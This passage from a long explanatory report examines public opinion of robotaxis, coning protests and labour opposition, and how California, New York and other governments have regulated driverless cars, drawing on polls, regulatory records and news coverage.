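GrowSF wanted this result and decided what to publish. But any bias in its wording or sample would mostly cancel out of the change if it was the same in both years. The Chronicle, an independent source, got compatible results for the later date. The 2023 figure has no similar check. It may have been unusually low, because AAA's survey also found a jump in fear that year, so some of the rise could be a recovery.

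The changing population and the pollster can explain only part of the rise. The polls can't separate familiarity from better performance, because San Franciscans got used to the cars while the cars were improving. If people simply get used to robotaxis, a company can expect hostility to fade wherever it stays long enough, but if performance matters more, a worse operator could lose the support that Waymo has won.

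### What a panel study would need to show

All of these polls interviewed different people each time. GrowSF takes the fall in strong opposition from 35% to 16% to mean that "the most vocal critics have been won over", but it could also have happened because critics moved away or stopped answering pollsters. A panel study, which interviews the same people repeatedly, could distinguish between these explanations.

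A study of whether familiarity changes minds would have to begin before a robotaxi service opens and cover similar cities that aren't getting one. Researchers would record when each person first saw a robotaxi, first got stuck behind one and first rode in one. There would be good evidence for an effect of familiarity if the same people grew more favorable after the cars arrived, residents of the comparison cities did not, and the change also appeared among people who never rode. To separate this effect from that of the cars' performance, researchers could compare cities where the cars often stall with cities where they seldom do.

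Interviewing riders before and after a trip isn't enough to show whether familiarity changes minds, because it leaves out people who would never get into a driverless car. This limitation applies to J.D. Power's 2023 finding that 47% of riders gained trust during a ride. It also applies to a field test, *The Effect of Robo-taxi User Experience on User Acceptance* (2020), which asked passengers beforehand how safe they thought autonomous driving was compared with human driving.

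A better method is to offer free rides to a random half of the panel. Let S be the share of each half who support the service afterward and R the share who rode. The effect of a ride on people who took one because of the offer is then

(S_offered − S_other) / (R_offered − R_other)

Suppose a study offers some people a free ride in a driverless car. If 40% of them ride, compared with 10% of the people without an offer, and 56% support the service, compared with 50%, then the effect of riding is the 6-point difference in support divided by the 30-point difference in ridership (6 ÷ 30), or 20 points. This works only if the offer changes opinion through the ride and not, for example, through gratitude for a free trip. Nobody seems to have published such a study of a commercial robotaxi service.

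### Fears about jobs

A comfortable ride does not reassure people who object to driverless cars because of the threat to drivers' jobs. Behram Wali, an urban planning scholar at the University of California, San Diego, analyzed the responses of 4,631 American adults to a November 2021 Pew survey. About 85% expected widespread driverless cars to cost ride-hailing and delivery drivers their jobs. More than 46% expected the income gap to widen, while about 6% expected it to narrow. More than 62% did not want to ride in a driverless car.

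The analysis appeared in 2026, but its data predate almost all robotaxi service. UC San Diego's *Americans Don't Just Fear Driverless Cars Will Crash* reports that people with more education, income and awareness of the technology were more willing to ride, but also more likely to expect job losses and inequality. Wali recommends retraining and stronger social safety nets. The Star's *Robotaxis could see 'public backlash' amid job loss fears, study says* (2026) quotes him saying he had not expected such fears.

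How concerned people seem about job losses depends on the question. In YouGov's May 2026 survey, 59% selected job losses as a disadvantage of driverless taxis, the same share as selected technical malfunctions. In the London poll, which let people choose up to three concerns, 25% chose job losses, far fewer than chose the cars' handling of emergencies. The 85% figure measures a prediction, and someone can make that prediction and still hail a robotaxi.

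### Acceptance in other countries

The largest recent analysis of acceptance across countries covers Level 3 cars, which still need a driver ready to take over, rather than driverless ones. Saravanos (2026), in *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles*, used survey answers from 18,603 drivers in 17 countries, including Brazil, South Africa, China and Sweden. The survey excluded people who almost never drive, who may be among the most likely robotaxi customers.

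Saravanos estimated how strongly people's beliefs were linked to their intention to use a driverless car, on a scale where 0 means no link. The strongest direct links were with expecting the car to be useful (0.382), thinking that people who matter to them would approve (0.331) and expecting to enjoy it (0.185). Age and gender had almost no link (−0.023 and −0.030). People who expected approval also tended to expect the car to be useful and enjoyable, and including these indirect links raised the total for approval to 0.825.

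The model accounts for 83% of the variation in intention, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the questions about usefulness and intention overlap almost completely. A statistical check of whether they measure different things gave 0.966, where 1 would mean they can't be told apart. People who like the idea of the car seem to agree with every favorable statement about it. Saravanos also pooled all 17 countries, so the results don't show where acceptance is higher.

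OpinionWay polled 8,418 adults in nine European capitals in November 2025 for Clean Cities, a network that campaigns for shared and electric transport. Across the nine cities, 37% supported autonomous vehicles and 35% opposed them. Support was highest in Sofia, at 48%, and opposition was highest in London and Madrid, at 38%, according to Clean Cities' *City dwellers committed to public transport, but ambivalent about robotaxis* (2026). The 42% opposition found in London in June 2026 came from a differently worded question, so it doesn't show that opposition grew there.

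### News about harassment

No study appears to have measured whether news of attacks on robotaxis changes what people think of them. YouGov's list of possible disadvantages of driverless cars includes malfunctions and liability but not hostile strangers. The Schaeffer Institute's researchers noted that Angelenos who doubt the cars' traffic safety may distrust Waymo's technology or the other drivers around it, but their survey didn't distinguish between these reasons.

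GrowSF's two San Francisco polls were taken 22 months apart, before and after the Chinatown fire and the tire slashings of 2024, yet support rose by 23 points between them. Any damage from the coverage was either brief or smaller than whatever raised support. Support might have risen further without the attacks, and the polls would have missed a dip that lasted a few weeks.

An experiment could settle more by giving random groups of people a report of an attack on an occupied robotaxi, a report of a robotaxi stalling in traffic or an unrelated story, then asking all of them about riding in robotaxis, allowing them and regulating them. The attack report might well affect these answers differently. A reader who pictures herself trapped in the back seat may no longer want to ride, but sympathy for the passenger may turn her against the attackers and leave her as willing as before to allow the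 service. Saravanos's result on approval by others suggests that a video of a crowd cheering an attack could also persuade viewers that people like them reject the cars. However, that survey asked about the opinions of people who matter to the respondent, which may not include a crowd of strangers.

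## What organised opponents say and do

Polls count indifferent voters and committed opponents equally, but regulators hear mainly from people who care enough to write in or attend a hearing. Nordhoff analyzed 325 public comments (2,283 sentences) about paid robotaxi rides in San Francisco, sent to the California Public Utilities Commission between February 2020 and August 2023. Only a few of the writers had ridden in a robotaxi.

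### Letters to the regulator

Nordhoff read the comments for recurring themes and gave each theme a list of keywords. A sentence counted toward a theme if it contained at least two of that theme's keywords. The privacy keywords included "surveillance", "cameras" and "civil rights".

| Complaint | Sentences |
|---|---|
| Collisions, near misses and other conflicts | 76 |
| No driver to communicate with | 76 |
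| Congestion and blocked roads | 52 |
| Poor access for disabled people | 51 |
| Loss of privacy | 42 |
| Unpredictable driving | 26 |
| No public say in the decision | 25 |
| Energy use and pollution | 21 |
| Unemployment | 19 |
| Harm to transit, walking and cycling | 17 |
| Unclear liability | 16 |

These counts are rough, because more than 80% of the sentences matched no theme, even if none was counted twice. Illegal driving scored zero, although Nordhoff quotes five comments about it, and praise for the cars' safety scored one, although she quotes eight. The method can also overcount. A sentence containing "pedestrian" and "crosswalk" would count as a complaint about communication even if the writer was praising the car for stopping. The table therefore doesn't show that commenters cared four times as much about communication as about jobs.

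The commenters also do not represent the city. They chose to write, they could read earlier comments first, and Nordhoff had no information about their age or income. Campaigners were also recruiting them. Slashdot's *Does 'Coning' Self-Driving Cars Protest Tech Industry Impacts?* quotes TechCrunch's view that the cone protests of July 2023 were partly meant to get more people to send angry comments to regulators. Nearly all of Nordhoff's themes are complaints, but a GrowSF poll taken a month after her data end found only a narrow majority of voters against the cars.

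Nordhoff treats resistance as a response to a perceived threat. In this account, which is a proposal, how threatened people feel depends on their age, disabilities and knowledge, how the cars behave, their own encounters with the cars, and what others say. One letter writer thought of the cars as "Cylon death machines" until taking a first ride, and then took about fifty more. The letters fit Nordhoff's account but can't be used to test it, because they include nobody who felt threatened and did nothing.

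### Safe Street Rebel's cones

Safe Street Rebel is a largely anonymous San Francisco group that campaigns for public transit and against cars, including those with drivers. In 2022, its members blocked cars parked in bike lanes. One activist told the technology newsletter Disconnect that some members had seen a cone disable a robotaxi during Critical Mass, a group bicycle ride, and realized that anyone in the city could get a cone.

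In July 2023, the group released a video explaining the trick and announced a "Week of Cone". It wanted residents to know that the Public Utilities Commission was about to vote on whether Waymo and Cruise could expand across the city and charge fares. The activist mainly complained that San Franciscans had never agreed to the experiment and that robotaxis would draw people away from transit.

A reporter for the local news site Mission Local (2023) followed four members on bicycles one Saturday night as they stopped three cars. On their best night that week, they had stopped about ten. Their rules were to cone only empty cars and to stay away from bus stops and the middle of intersections. But they failed to see a woman through the dark windows of one Waymo, and she swore at them. After that, they agreed to say "clear" once they were sure a car was empty.

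Waymo called coning vandalism and said it would notify the police. Cruise said it risked causing congestion. The city's transportation agency had its own complaints about stalled robotaxis, but refused to endorse anything that might cause more of them. The agency's reply is the most awkward for the group, because coning causes the same street blockages that the group objects to.

The commission postponed its vote from July 13 to August 10, and the group took the delay as a sign that its campaign was working. The commission then approved the expansion by 3 votes to 1.

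### Drivers and their unions

Organized labor was divided in 2023. Three members of Safe Street Rebel, writing for California DSA (Democratic Socialists of America), list the taxi drivers' alliance and the Teamsters, a large union of truck and delivery drivers, among the opponents. But two other union locals had signed a labor agreement with Cruise and spoke in favor of expansion.

Opposition has since spread to other cities. In October 2025, a coalition called Labor United Against Waymo rallied in Boston for a city ordinance that would require a study of driverless cars and create an advisory board, according to the Teamsters (2025). Abby O'Brien, a paramedic and union member, warned that a robotaxi that freezes in front of an ambulance could kill a patient.

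About two dozen Uber and Lyft drivers and supporters protested outside the state commission in San Francisco in January 2026 (Newsday, 2026). On March 2, a larger alliance of ride-hailing drivers, Teamsters, firefighters and city workers rallied before a city hearing on the December power outage that had stranded Waymo's cars. They wanted the cars off the road until the company had dealt with public safety concerns, according to *Uber and Lyft drivers join freight, delivery, and San Francisco city* (2026), an account by the city workers' union, SEIU 1021. In July, the Teamsters (2026) and two other unions testified in Washington, D.C., against a bill to allow driverless taxis. In October, Petersen's *Drivers' unions rally against Waymo* (2026) reported similar testimony in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

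Small turnouts understate unions' influence, because politicians also consider how many members a union has. After meeting with labor leaders, including those of a union representing more than 70,000 drivers, the Massachusetts governor's office dropped a provision that would have legalized driverless ride-hailing (Wilkins, 2026, *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*). Unions can also have allies with other motives, and Sellers argues that Uber sided with a union out of concern about Waymo, not employees (2026, *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union*).

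Some drivers want compensation as well as limits. Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026) reports that a drivers' union asked the city council for a fee of 50 cents to $1 on each robotaxi ride, to pay for training and grants. Charged on all 500,000 rides a week that Waymo was providing nationwide in March, the fee would raise $13 million to $26 million a year. That would help a few thousand displaced drivers but would be very little if shared among hundreds of thousands.

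### San Diego's transit board

The San Diego Metropolitan Transit System runs buses and trolleys and also regulates taxis in ten cities. In January 2026, after a request from its taxi committee, its board voted 12 to 1 to oppose the expansion of driverless taxis without local oversight. Sean Elo-Rivera, the city councilman who proposed the resolution, said that no company should "quietly replace people with machines just to boost profits" (KPBS, *MTS board opposes expansion of Waymo in San Diego*, 2026).

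Members had different reasons for voting yes, according to minutes published by the San Diego Metropolitan Transit System (2026). Elo-Rivera spoke about jobs, safety and local control, while Ronn Hall said the main purpose was local control. Mark Fleming, who cast the only vote against, would have supported a measure limited to local control but thought this one aimed to hinder innovation. He also argued that human drivers cause more disruption.

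The board discussed whether to file a formal protest with the state. A protest might have required the agency to show that Waymo would harm it. Elo-Rivera accepted a position letter as a first step. Waymo has since opened to riders in San Diego.

### Taxi drivers in Wuhan

In China, the best-known complaints were about income. Digital Watch's *Driverless taxis gain traction in Wuhan amid controversy and competition* reports that a Wuhan taxi company wrote to the city's transport authority about Apollo Go in late June 2024. Four of 159 taxis had stopped operating since April because of falling income, according to Bangkok Post's *Baidu robotaxis draw complaints from human drivers*. Ordinary turnover might also produce a loss of that size, 2.5%.

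The difference in fares was harder to dismiss. That July, Zhang and Zhou paid 5.1 yuan (70 US cents) for a 12-kilometer robotaxi ride that would have cost 29 yuan in an ordinary taxi (*Baidu's Robotaxi Service Gathers Steam in Wuhan With Low Prices Amid Challenges*, 2024). No taxi driver could live on such fares, and drivers lost the same income whether the cause was better technology or a temporary subsidy. The fares were discounts, however, and Deng and He's passengers reported much higher prices by late 2025.

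Other residents complained that the cars were slow. Fortune (2024) reports that people in Wuhan nicknamed them "silly radishes", a play on the service's Chinese name. The Thaiger's *Baidu’s robotaxis face backlash from Wuhan taxi drivers* reports more than 300 complaints on a government website, but also an average passenger rating of 4.9 out of 5.

### Consent

In London, drivers are campaigning before any commercial service has begun. The IWGB union's petition *Sadiq Khan, Say NO to driverless cars* (2026) accuses technology companies of turning the city into "their next experiment". San Franciscans made the same complaint in their letters. Unlike passengers, pedestrians face the risk of a new machine without having accepted it in return for a ride. In California they can't appeal to their city councils either, because state agencies issue the permits. The governor appoints the utilities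 commissioners, one of whom used to be a lawyer for Cruise.

Nobody asks pedestrians to consent to human drivers either, and voters do elect the governor. Waymo's cars also crash less often than human drivers, as Teoh and colleagues found, though it isn't yet clear that pedestrians are safer. The journalist David Zipper is more doubtful. In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (2026), he argues that even if the technology proves less dangerous, there are many better ways to prevent deaths.

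The stronger part of the opponents' argument is about who should regulate the cars. San Francisco has long licensed its own taxis, as Tim Redmond points out in 48 Hills' *Cruise and Waymo are finding widespread opposition*, so it is odd that it can't license robotaxis. But if each city made its own rules, cars could be stopped at every municipal boundary, and local control wouldn't guarantee the result campaigners want. The activist who spoke to Disconnect said most residents were unhappy with the cars. That was roughly true in 2023, but within two years most voters supported them.

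### Public costs and lost work

Opponents object that robotaxi companies make money on public streets while other people deal with their failures. One commenter described a bus with more than 20 people on board waiting behind an empty robotaxi. San Francisco's police and fire departments counted 55 cases in six months in which driverless cars interfered with rescue work, according to KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*. Safe Street Rebel also points to Uber and Lyft, which promised to reduce congestion. In 2020, the county transportation authority found that the two companies had caused most of the city's new congestion.

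The companies reply that their cars are safer than human drivers, which benefits everyone on the street. Crash rates don't count delayed ambulances, so they don't address this complaint. A city could charge the companies for blocking streets and driving without passengers, without banning the cars. San Francisco's tax of about 3.25% on Uber and Lyft rides also applied to robotaxis in 2023, but a tax on fares gives a company no reason to reduce empty driving.

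Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, says the company still needs technicians and operators (Burleigh, 2026). This is true but doesn't answer the drivers' concern about jobs. To become cheaper than taxis, robotaxis will probably need less paid work per ride, so the new jobs can replace the old ones only if people take many more rides. The drivers' evidence is also weak. The Atlanta union says its members have had lower pay and longer waits since Waymo arrived in June 2025, but it offers no comparison with a similar city.

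Losing driving work could be especially hard for people who took it up because another job disappeared. Liu Yi, who began driving part-time in Wuhan when construction work slowed, said "Everyone will go hungry" in an interview for *China's drivers fret as robotaxis pick up pace* (Wu and Wang, 2024).

### Cars that nobody can ticket

Joseph Augusto, an Uber and Lyft driver at the January protest, told Newsday that he wasn't against technology but that robotaxi companies didn't seem to be "held to the same standards as us drivers". A driver who runs a red light can get a ticket, lose his license or go to jail, but the police who stopped a Waymo in San Bruno could not use any of these penalties.

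Regulators can restrict a company's whole fleet at once, a power they lack over individual drivers. In August 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles made Cruise halve its San Francisco fleet after one of its cars collided with a fire truck. But regulators need to know what went wrong, and SEIU 1021 says Waymo treats its data on emergencies as confidential. Publishing this data would answer much of the objection, and it's hard to see how it would make the cars less safe.

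Disability advocates have also asked for enforceable requirements. In March 2026, the San Diego Accessibility Advisory Board's *Ensuring Equitable and Accessible Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles in San Diego* (2026) urged the city to require that at least 10% of the fleet be wheelchair-accessible, with waits no longer than for other cars. The board also wanted help for passengers who can't get in or secure a wheelchair alone, which a driverless car can't give. It didn't ask the city to keep Waymo out, and it described wheelchair access in existing taxis, Ubers and Lyfts as severely limited. Protecting drivers' jobs would therefore not be enough to give disabled people good service.

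### Whether obstruction can be legitimate protest

People who defend coning can point out that it has much in common with a sit-in. It did no lasting damage and usually held up an empty car for a short time, and the group timed it to a public decision and explained its reasons. San Francisco also has a tradition of such protests. KQED mentions activists blockading the private buses that took Google employees to work.

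Unlike most people at a sit-in, the protesters wore masks and stayed anonymous because they weren't sure that coning was legal. People who break a law in protest normally strengthen their case by accepting the penalty, which shows that they are serious and lets a court weigh the harm. Opponents could also speak at the commission's hearings, and many did, but a minute to address appointed officials is a weak substitute for a vote.

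Coning disrupts bystanders, as a march or a strike does. By that standard, coning an empty car on a quiet street seems defensible, but coning an occupied one does not, because a passenger at night can't tell a protester from an attacker. Safe Street Rebel's rules reflect this distinction, but the group used a video to invite the whole city to join in, including people who would ignore the rules. The later cases against Quinn and the man in Denver both involve cones, although nothing links either of them to the group.

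### Campaigners and violence

Safe Street Rebel's members told Mission Local that their "enemies are cars, not people in cars". Broke-Ass Stuart's *Safe Street Rebel* lists a rule that actions shouldn't physically endanger anyone involved. The article for California DSA compares the campaign to the Luddites, the 19th-century artisans who sabotaged machines, but recommends coning partly because it causes no permanent damage. The unions have kept to rallies, hearings and demands for new rules. The Teamsters and SEIU 1021 statements on the Boston, San Francisco and Washington rallies neither encourage nor condemn attacks on the cars.

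After people burned Waymos in Los Angeles in June 2025, two Safe Street Rebel organizers spoke to Gazetteer SF for its article *The robotaxis are scared*. Anne said the cars were "drones on the ground" that filmed people, and blamed federal immigration agents for the chaos around the protests. Austin thought the attacks showed "significant opposition or dissatisfaction to Waymos". The article doesn't quote either of them approving of the fires or condemning them.

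Campaigners aren't responsible for strangers' attacks and needn't condemn each one, but silence is harder to defend when they use the attacks as evidence for their cause, as Austin did. The attacks were also poor evidence, since most San Francisco voters supported the cars by then.

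## What has prompted new rules for driverless cars

Hostility toward robotaxis could change the law in four ways. Attacks and protests could show lawmakers how strongly some residents object. They could turn the wider public against the cars, and lawmakers could then follow public opinion. They could lead companies to change their service, for example by avoiding a neighborhood, which would change what there is to regulate. Or lawmakers could side with the companies and punish people who interfere with the cars, much as American cities once wrote jaywalking rules to keep pedestrians out of motorists' way.

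These routes should leave different traces. If officials took attacks or protests as a signal, they might mention them when explaining a decision. If public opinion led to stricter rules, it should have turned against the cars before the rules changed. Changes in a company's service are harder to trace, because a company that quietly leaves an area may prevent the complaint that would have led to a bill. New offenses would appear in the law.

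The official reasons for a rule and its date are both imperfect evidence of what prompted it. Agencies have to justify decisions on grounds that their own rules allow, and few politicians would admit that vandals had influenced them. Dates are most useful for ruling causes out, since a rule can't have been prompted by something that happened after it was made.

### The 2023 vote for paid service

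The California Public Utilities Commission's vote of August 10, 2023 is a good test of whether protest predicts regulation, because loud opposition came just before it. In July, the activist group Safe Street Rebel had put traffic cones on driverless cars. Every member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors opposed expanding paid driverless rides, and public comment at the hearing lasted six and a half hours, Mission Local reported. The commission still approved the expansion. Until then, Waymo could charge for a ride only with a safety driver on board, and Cruise could charge for driverless rides only in parts of the city between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., according to the commission's *CPUC Approves Permits for Cruise and Waymo to Charge Fares* (2023). Afterward, both could charge for driverless rides at any hour.

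*Resolution TL-19144* (2023) gives the California Public Utilities Commission's reasons for its decision on Waymo. The company had applied through an "advice letter", a procedure in which staff check an application against requirements the commission has already set, in this case in 2020. San Francisco's transportation agencies and its disability office filed a protest, asking the commission to keep the cars out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours, and to let the fleet grow only in steps. But the procedure doesn't allow a protest that reopens an earlier decision or rests purely on policy, so staff treated the city's protest as a comment.

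The city's main evidence was a list of cars that had stopped and blocked traffic. The commission called such stops concerning but described the reports as "anecdotes" that weren't robust enough to change its findings. The city had conceded that most of the cars on its list weren't Waymo's. The city couldn't tell whether Waymo's cars behaved better or just drove less, because the companies kept much of their data confidential.

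The city also calculated that Waymo's cars appeared to injure people more often than human drivers did. The commission rejected the calculation because it covered only about 1.9 million miles and used a national average that mixes city streets with rural highways. The statistical objection was right, since the city seems to have relied on two injury crashes, and two crashes in 1.9 million miles are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 13 to 380 per 100 million miles. In one crash, Waymo reported that its car hadn't touched anything, and in the other a driver had hit the Waymo car from behind.

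However, the commission had no better figures. John Reynolds, the commissioner who used to work for Cruise, said on the day of the vote that it didn't yet have the data to compare the cars with human drivers. The lack of data hurt the city's case rather than the companies', because the procedure required the commission to judge whether the application was complete, not whether the cars were safe enough. The commission left vehicle safety to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had already approved Waymo's cars for all of San Francisco at all hours.

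The commission received 38 letters in favor of Waymo's application, from groups including the American Council of the Blind, Mothers Against Drunk Driving and several chambers of commerce, but only the city's protest and two other letters of concern. It's unclear whether the letters made a difference, since the decision depended on a checklist, not the number of supporters.

The resolution mentions neither cones nor vandalism. Genevieve Shiroma, the only commissioner to vote no, was concerned about cars blocking emergency crews and wanted to wait until November 1 so that the companies could explain how they would keep their cars out of emergency scenes. The fire department had recorded 55 cases of cars getting in its way, over a year and a half according to Mission Local or six months according to KQED. Safe Street Rebel believed its cones had helped delay the vote from July to August, but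 the delay did not change the result.

### How Cruise lost its permits

Seventy-five days after the vote, the DMV took Cruise's driverless cars off the road. It had already asked the company to halve its fleet after one of the cars collided with a fire truck, according to InsideEVs. On October 2, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise did not disclose the full details of the collision to the DMV, according to KQED.

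The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists four legal grounds for the October 24 suspension, which amount to two complaints, that the cars weren't safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Under the California Public Utilities Commission's rules, losing the DMV permit automatically ended Cruise's permission to carry paying passengers.

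Waymo was operating in the same city as Cruise that month, under the same two regulators, and protesters had put traffic cones on its cars too, but the DMV left its permit alone. General hostility to robotaxis therefore can't explain why Cruise lost its permits, whereas the crash and the company's account of it can. The protests may still have made officials quicker to act, though nothing in the DMV's statement suggests this. A company that misleads its safety regulator could expect the same treatment in a city with no protesters.

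### Police notices and the emergency phone line

California next made rules about cars that break traffic laws or get in the way. In 2024 the legislature passed Assembly Bill (AB) 1777, whose main requirements took effect on July 1, 2026. When a driverless car breaks a traffic law, a police officer can now send a "notice of noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must report it to the DMV. The law sets no fine, and the DMV decides how repeated notices will affect a company's permits, according to FOX 11 Los Angeles' *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* (2026).

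The rest of AB 1777 is for emergency crews. Each company must run a phone line for them whenever its cars are on the road and answer within 30 seconds. Each car needs a two-way voice link, so that a firefighter beside it can talk to someone. Officials can also send a company an electronic boundary around an emergency, and the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid the area within two minutes.

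Cars that stopped in the street were the "driving force" behind AB 1777, according to *SB 1246* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's staff analysis of a later bill. The dates fit this explanation, because San Francisco had been complaining to the state about them since at least January 2023. The law could not have been a response to the driverless car that police in San Bruno couldn't ticket, because that happened in September 2025, a year after the law passed.

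The DMV also revised its own regulations on April 28, 2026. Previously, it could punish a company only by suspending or revoking its permit, a severe penalty for a failure such as blocking a bus lane. It can now reduce a company's fleet, service area or hours, or require a person on board. These smaller penalties let the DMV act on minor failures, so the change could affect everyday service more than AB 1777 does.

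### The blackout and the fines

On December 20, 2025, an outage cut power to much of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or longer. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one of them waited on hold for 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive. More than 60 cars had to be moved, in two cases by emergency crews, according to *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (Conklin, 2026).

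Dave Cortese, a state senator from San Jose, used the outage to argue for Senate Bill (SB) 1246. His office's *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles* describes approximately 1,500 stalled vehicles. That figure seems to be a count of stops rather than cars, since Waymo had about 3,000 cars in all its cities and one car can stop several times. The office also cites an August 2025 incident in which a driverless car got stuck near a grass fire outside Redwood City and a highway patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to reach and move it.

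The union SEIU California sponsored the bill, and firefighters, highway patrol officers and the Teamsters supported it. About three dozen companies and business groups opposed it, including Tesla, Zoox and the industry's trade association. They argued that the legislature should first see how AB 1777 and the DMV's new regulations worked. The Senate passed the bill 27 to 9, but the Assembly's transportation committee then recommended softening it.

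| Subject | Bill in May 2026 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Remote staff | At least one for every five robotaxis | No ratio |
| Licenses | California license for remote staff and technicians | U.S. license for remote drivers |
| Blocked lane, no emergency | $1,000 after five minutes | No fixed time limit |
| Blocked emergency crews | $10,000 | Up to $10,000, after 30 minutes |

The committee's objections to the staffing ratio were partly sound. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty for its 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If all the cars were running, one for every five would mean 600 people. Bogg and Birrell's finding that a person supervises automated vehicles best when watching five to seven of them doesn't directly support the ratio, because Waymo's assistants mostly answer cars that request help and don't watch them continuously. The outage showed that 70 people can be far too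 few when hundreds of cars request help at once. A requirement to answer calls in time deals with that problem whatever the ratio, and AB 1777 already contains one.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect in July 2028. According to *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, companies must send a technician when emergency officials ask for one, let officials have a car shut down or moved, tell cities when an outage affects their vehicles, and report their response times every quarter.

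The largest fine applies only if a car blocks an ambulance, fire truck or police car for more than 30 minutes after officials ask for a technician, which is a very long time at a fire. The car near Redwood City was in the way for about half an hour, so the same incident might cost a company nothing under the new law. The duty to send a technician and the quarterly reports will probably matter more than the fine, because a city can use them to show a pattern of slow responses.

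### Which California bills failed

California's legislators tried to regulate more than driverless cars blocking streets and emergency crews. The committee's list of earlier bills shows which proposals passed.

| Bill | Main proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AB 316 (2023), AB 2286 (2024) | A person on board heavy driverless trucks | Governor vetoed both |
| SB 915 (2024) | Local permission for robotaxi service | Stopped in committee |
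| AB 3061 (2024) | Company reports on crashes, traffic violations and harassment | Governor vetoed it |
| AB 1777 (2024) | Police notices and emergency phone line | Law |
| AB 33 (2025) | No driverless deliveries to homes or shops | Inactive in the Senate |
| SB 1246 (2026) | Emergency response | Law |

The bills to require people in trucks and to stop driverless deliveries would have protected driving jobs most directly, and none of them became law. Cortese also wrote SB 915, which would have given cities the veto that San Francisco's officials and campaigners wanted. It failed, but his bill on emergency response passed two years later. Many of the same unions backed both bills, so the difference in outcome probably owes much to their subjects, as it is easier to oppose a city veto over a new industry than to oppose a fire department.

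Labor's influence is still visible in the details of SB 1246. In July, the California Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026) analyzed a version that let a company use outside technicians only if their employer had at least 50 of them. The committee's staff called this minimum "seemingly arbitrary" as a safety measure, since a small tow company nearby might clear a street faster. It makes more sense as a labor measure, because large employers are easier to unionize. SEIU also argued openly that remote jobs should be in the United States because robotaxis were replacing American drivers.

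The outage was therefore the public justification for the bill, and a union that already wanted tighter rules provided a sponsor. The documents don't show whether the bill would have passed with only one of these. But the outage did help the union, whose argument about jobs had not been enough to pass the earlier bills.

### The July 4 traffic jam and Congress

Stalled Waymos added to gridlock in San Francisco on July 4, 2026, but the jam can't have prompted SB 1246. By July 1, the Senate had passed the bill and both Assembly committees had reviewed it. At most, the jam made the final votes and the governor's signature easier.

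After Waymo's failures in San Francisco, Kevin Mullin, a congressman from the Bay Area, proposed federal standards on July 28 to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews, driving through crime scenes or backing up intersections (Pho, 2026, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*). Mayor Lurie joined him at the announcement. Lurie had welcomed Waymo onto car-free Market Street only a year earlier, when the cars were a popular novelty, but he backed stricter rules after their failures became a problem for him as mayor.

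Unlike state laws, a federal standard could require the same override controls for driverless cars in every city, so a firefighter could learn them once. Federal law generally stops states from setting vehicle standards that conflict with national ones, and the transportation committee's staff doubted that California could design its own override system. But a national standard could also stop states from adding stricter rules in response to failures that Congress hadn't foreseen.

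### New York's refusal

New York is the clearest case of a government holding back robotaxis that hadn't caused trouble on its streets. In January 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed letting companies apply to run driverless pilot services outside New York City, but she withdrew the plan on February 19. Her spokesperson said that after talks with interested parties and legislators it was clear that "the support was not there" (Transport Topics, *New York Pulls Robotaxi Plan in Blow to Waymo Expansion*, 2026). This explanation was political and included no objection to the cars themselves.

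The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which represents more than 20,000 drivers, opposed the plan and celebrated its defeat. Its director, Bhairavi Desai, argued that excluding New York City would not protect the city's drivers, because drivers who lost work upstate would move there and compete for fares. Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*, credits the taxi lobby, unions and the mayor with keeping the company out.

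Waymo also lobbied New York State officials, spending $1.1 million in the first half of 2026, while Uber and a group it funds spent $13.8 million (Jefferson, 2026, *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year*). Uber got most of the changes to car insurance law that it wanted, and Jefferson notes that spending and results went together. Two companies are too few to prove a link, and they were asking for very different things. The timing also weakens the case for one, because if Waymo spent at an even pace, it had spent only about $300,000 when Hochul gave up. Waymo continued its efforts in September by backing a new advocacy group that includes former elected officials and presents driverless cars as a traffic safety measure (Jefferson, 2026, *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars*).

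Waymo's permit to test in New York City ended soon after the governor's proposal. The city transportation department's page *Autonomous Vehicles in New York City* lists the permit as covering eight vehicles through March 31, 2026. Mayor Eric Adams's administration had granted it, and Zohran Mamdani's let it lapse. Letting a permit expire requires no written decision, so there are no official findings. The closest thing to a stated reason is a department spokesperson's comment in West Side Spirit's *Waymo’s Robot Car Testing Ends in NYC After Permits Expire* that public safety was the priority in testing and that any policy would "center workers and their well-being".

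An article in Vital City, a New York policy journal, argued that Waymo had passed its road test but failed politically, since the city reported no collisions in seven months. That record is weak evidence that the cars passed. If each of the eight cars drove 100 miles a day, together they covered about 170,000 miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 0.7 police-reportable crashes at the rate Teoh and colleagues found in other cities, and so about an even chance of having none. Waymo's cars also had trained specialists at the wheel. The claim that Waymo failed politically is better supported, because the city did not cite a safety failure as a reason for stopping.

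*Cities Like NYC Shouldn't Fall For Robotaxi Hype* (Zipper, 2026) takes the city's side. A government can decide, even without a crash, that it would rather have something else on its streets, and refusing a service before it starts is much easier than removing one people use. San Francisco's officials learned this in 2023, when they asked for limits on cars already driving around the city.

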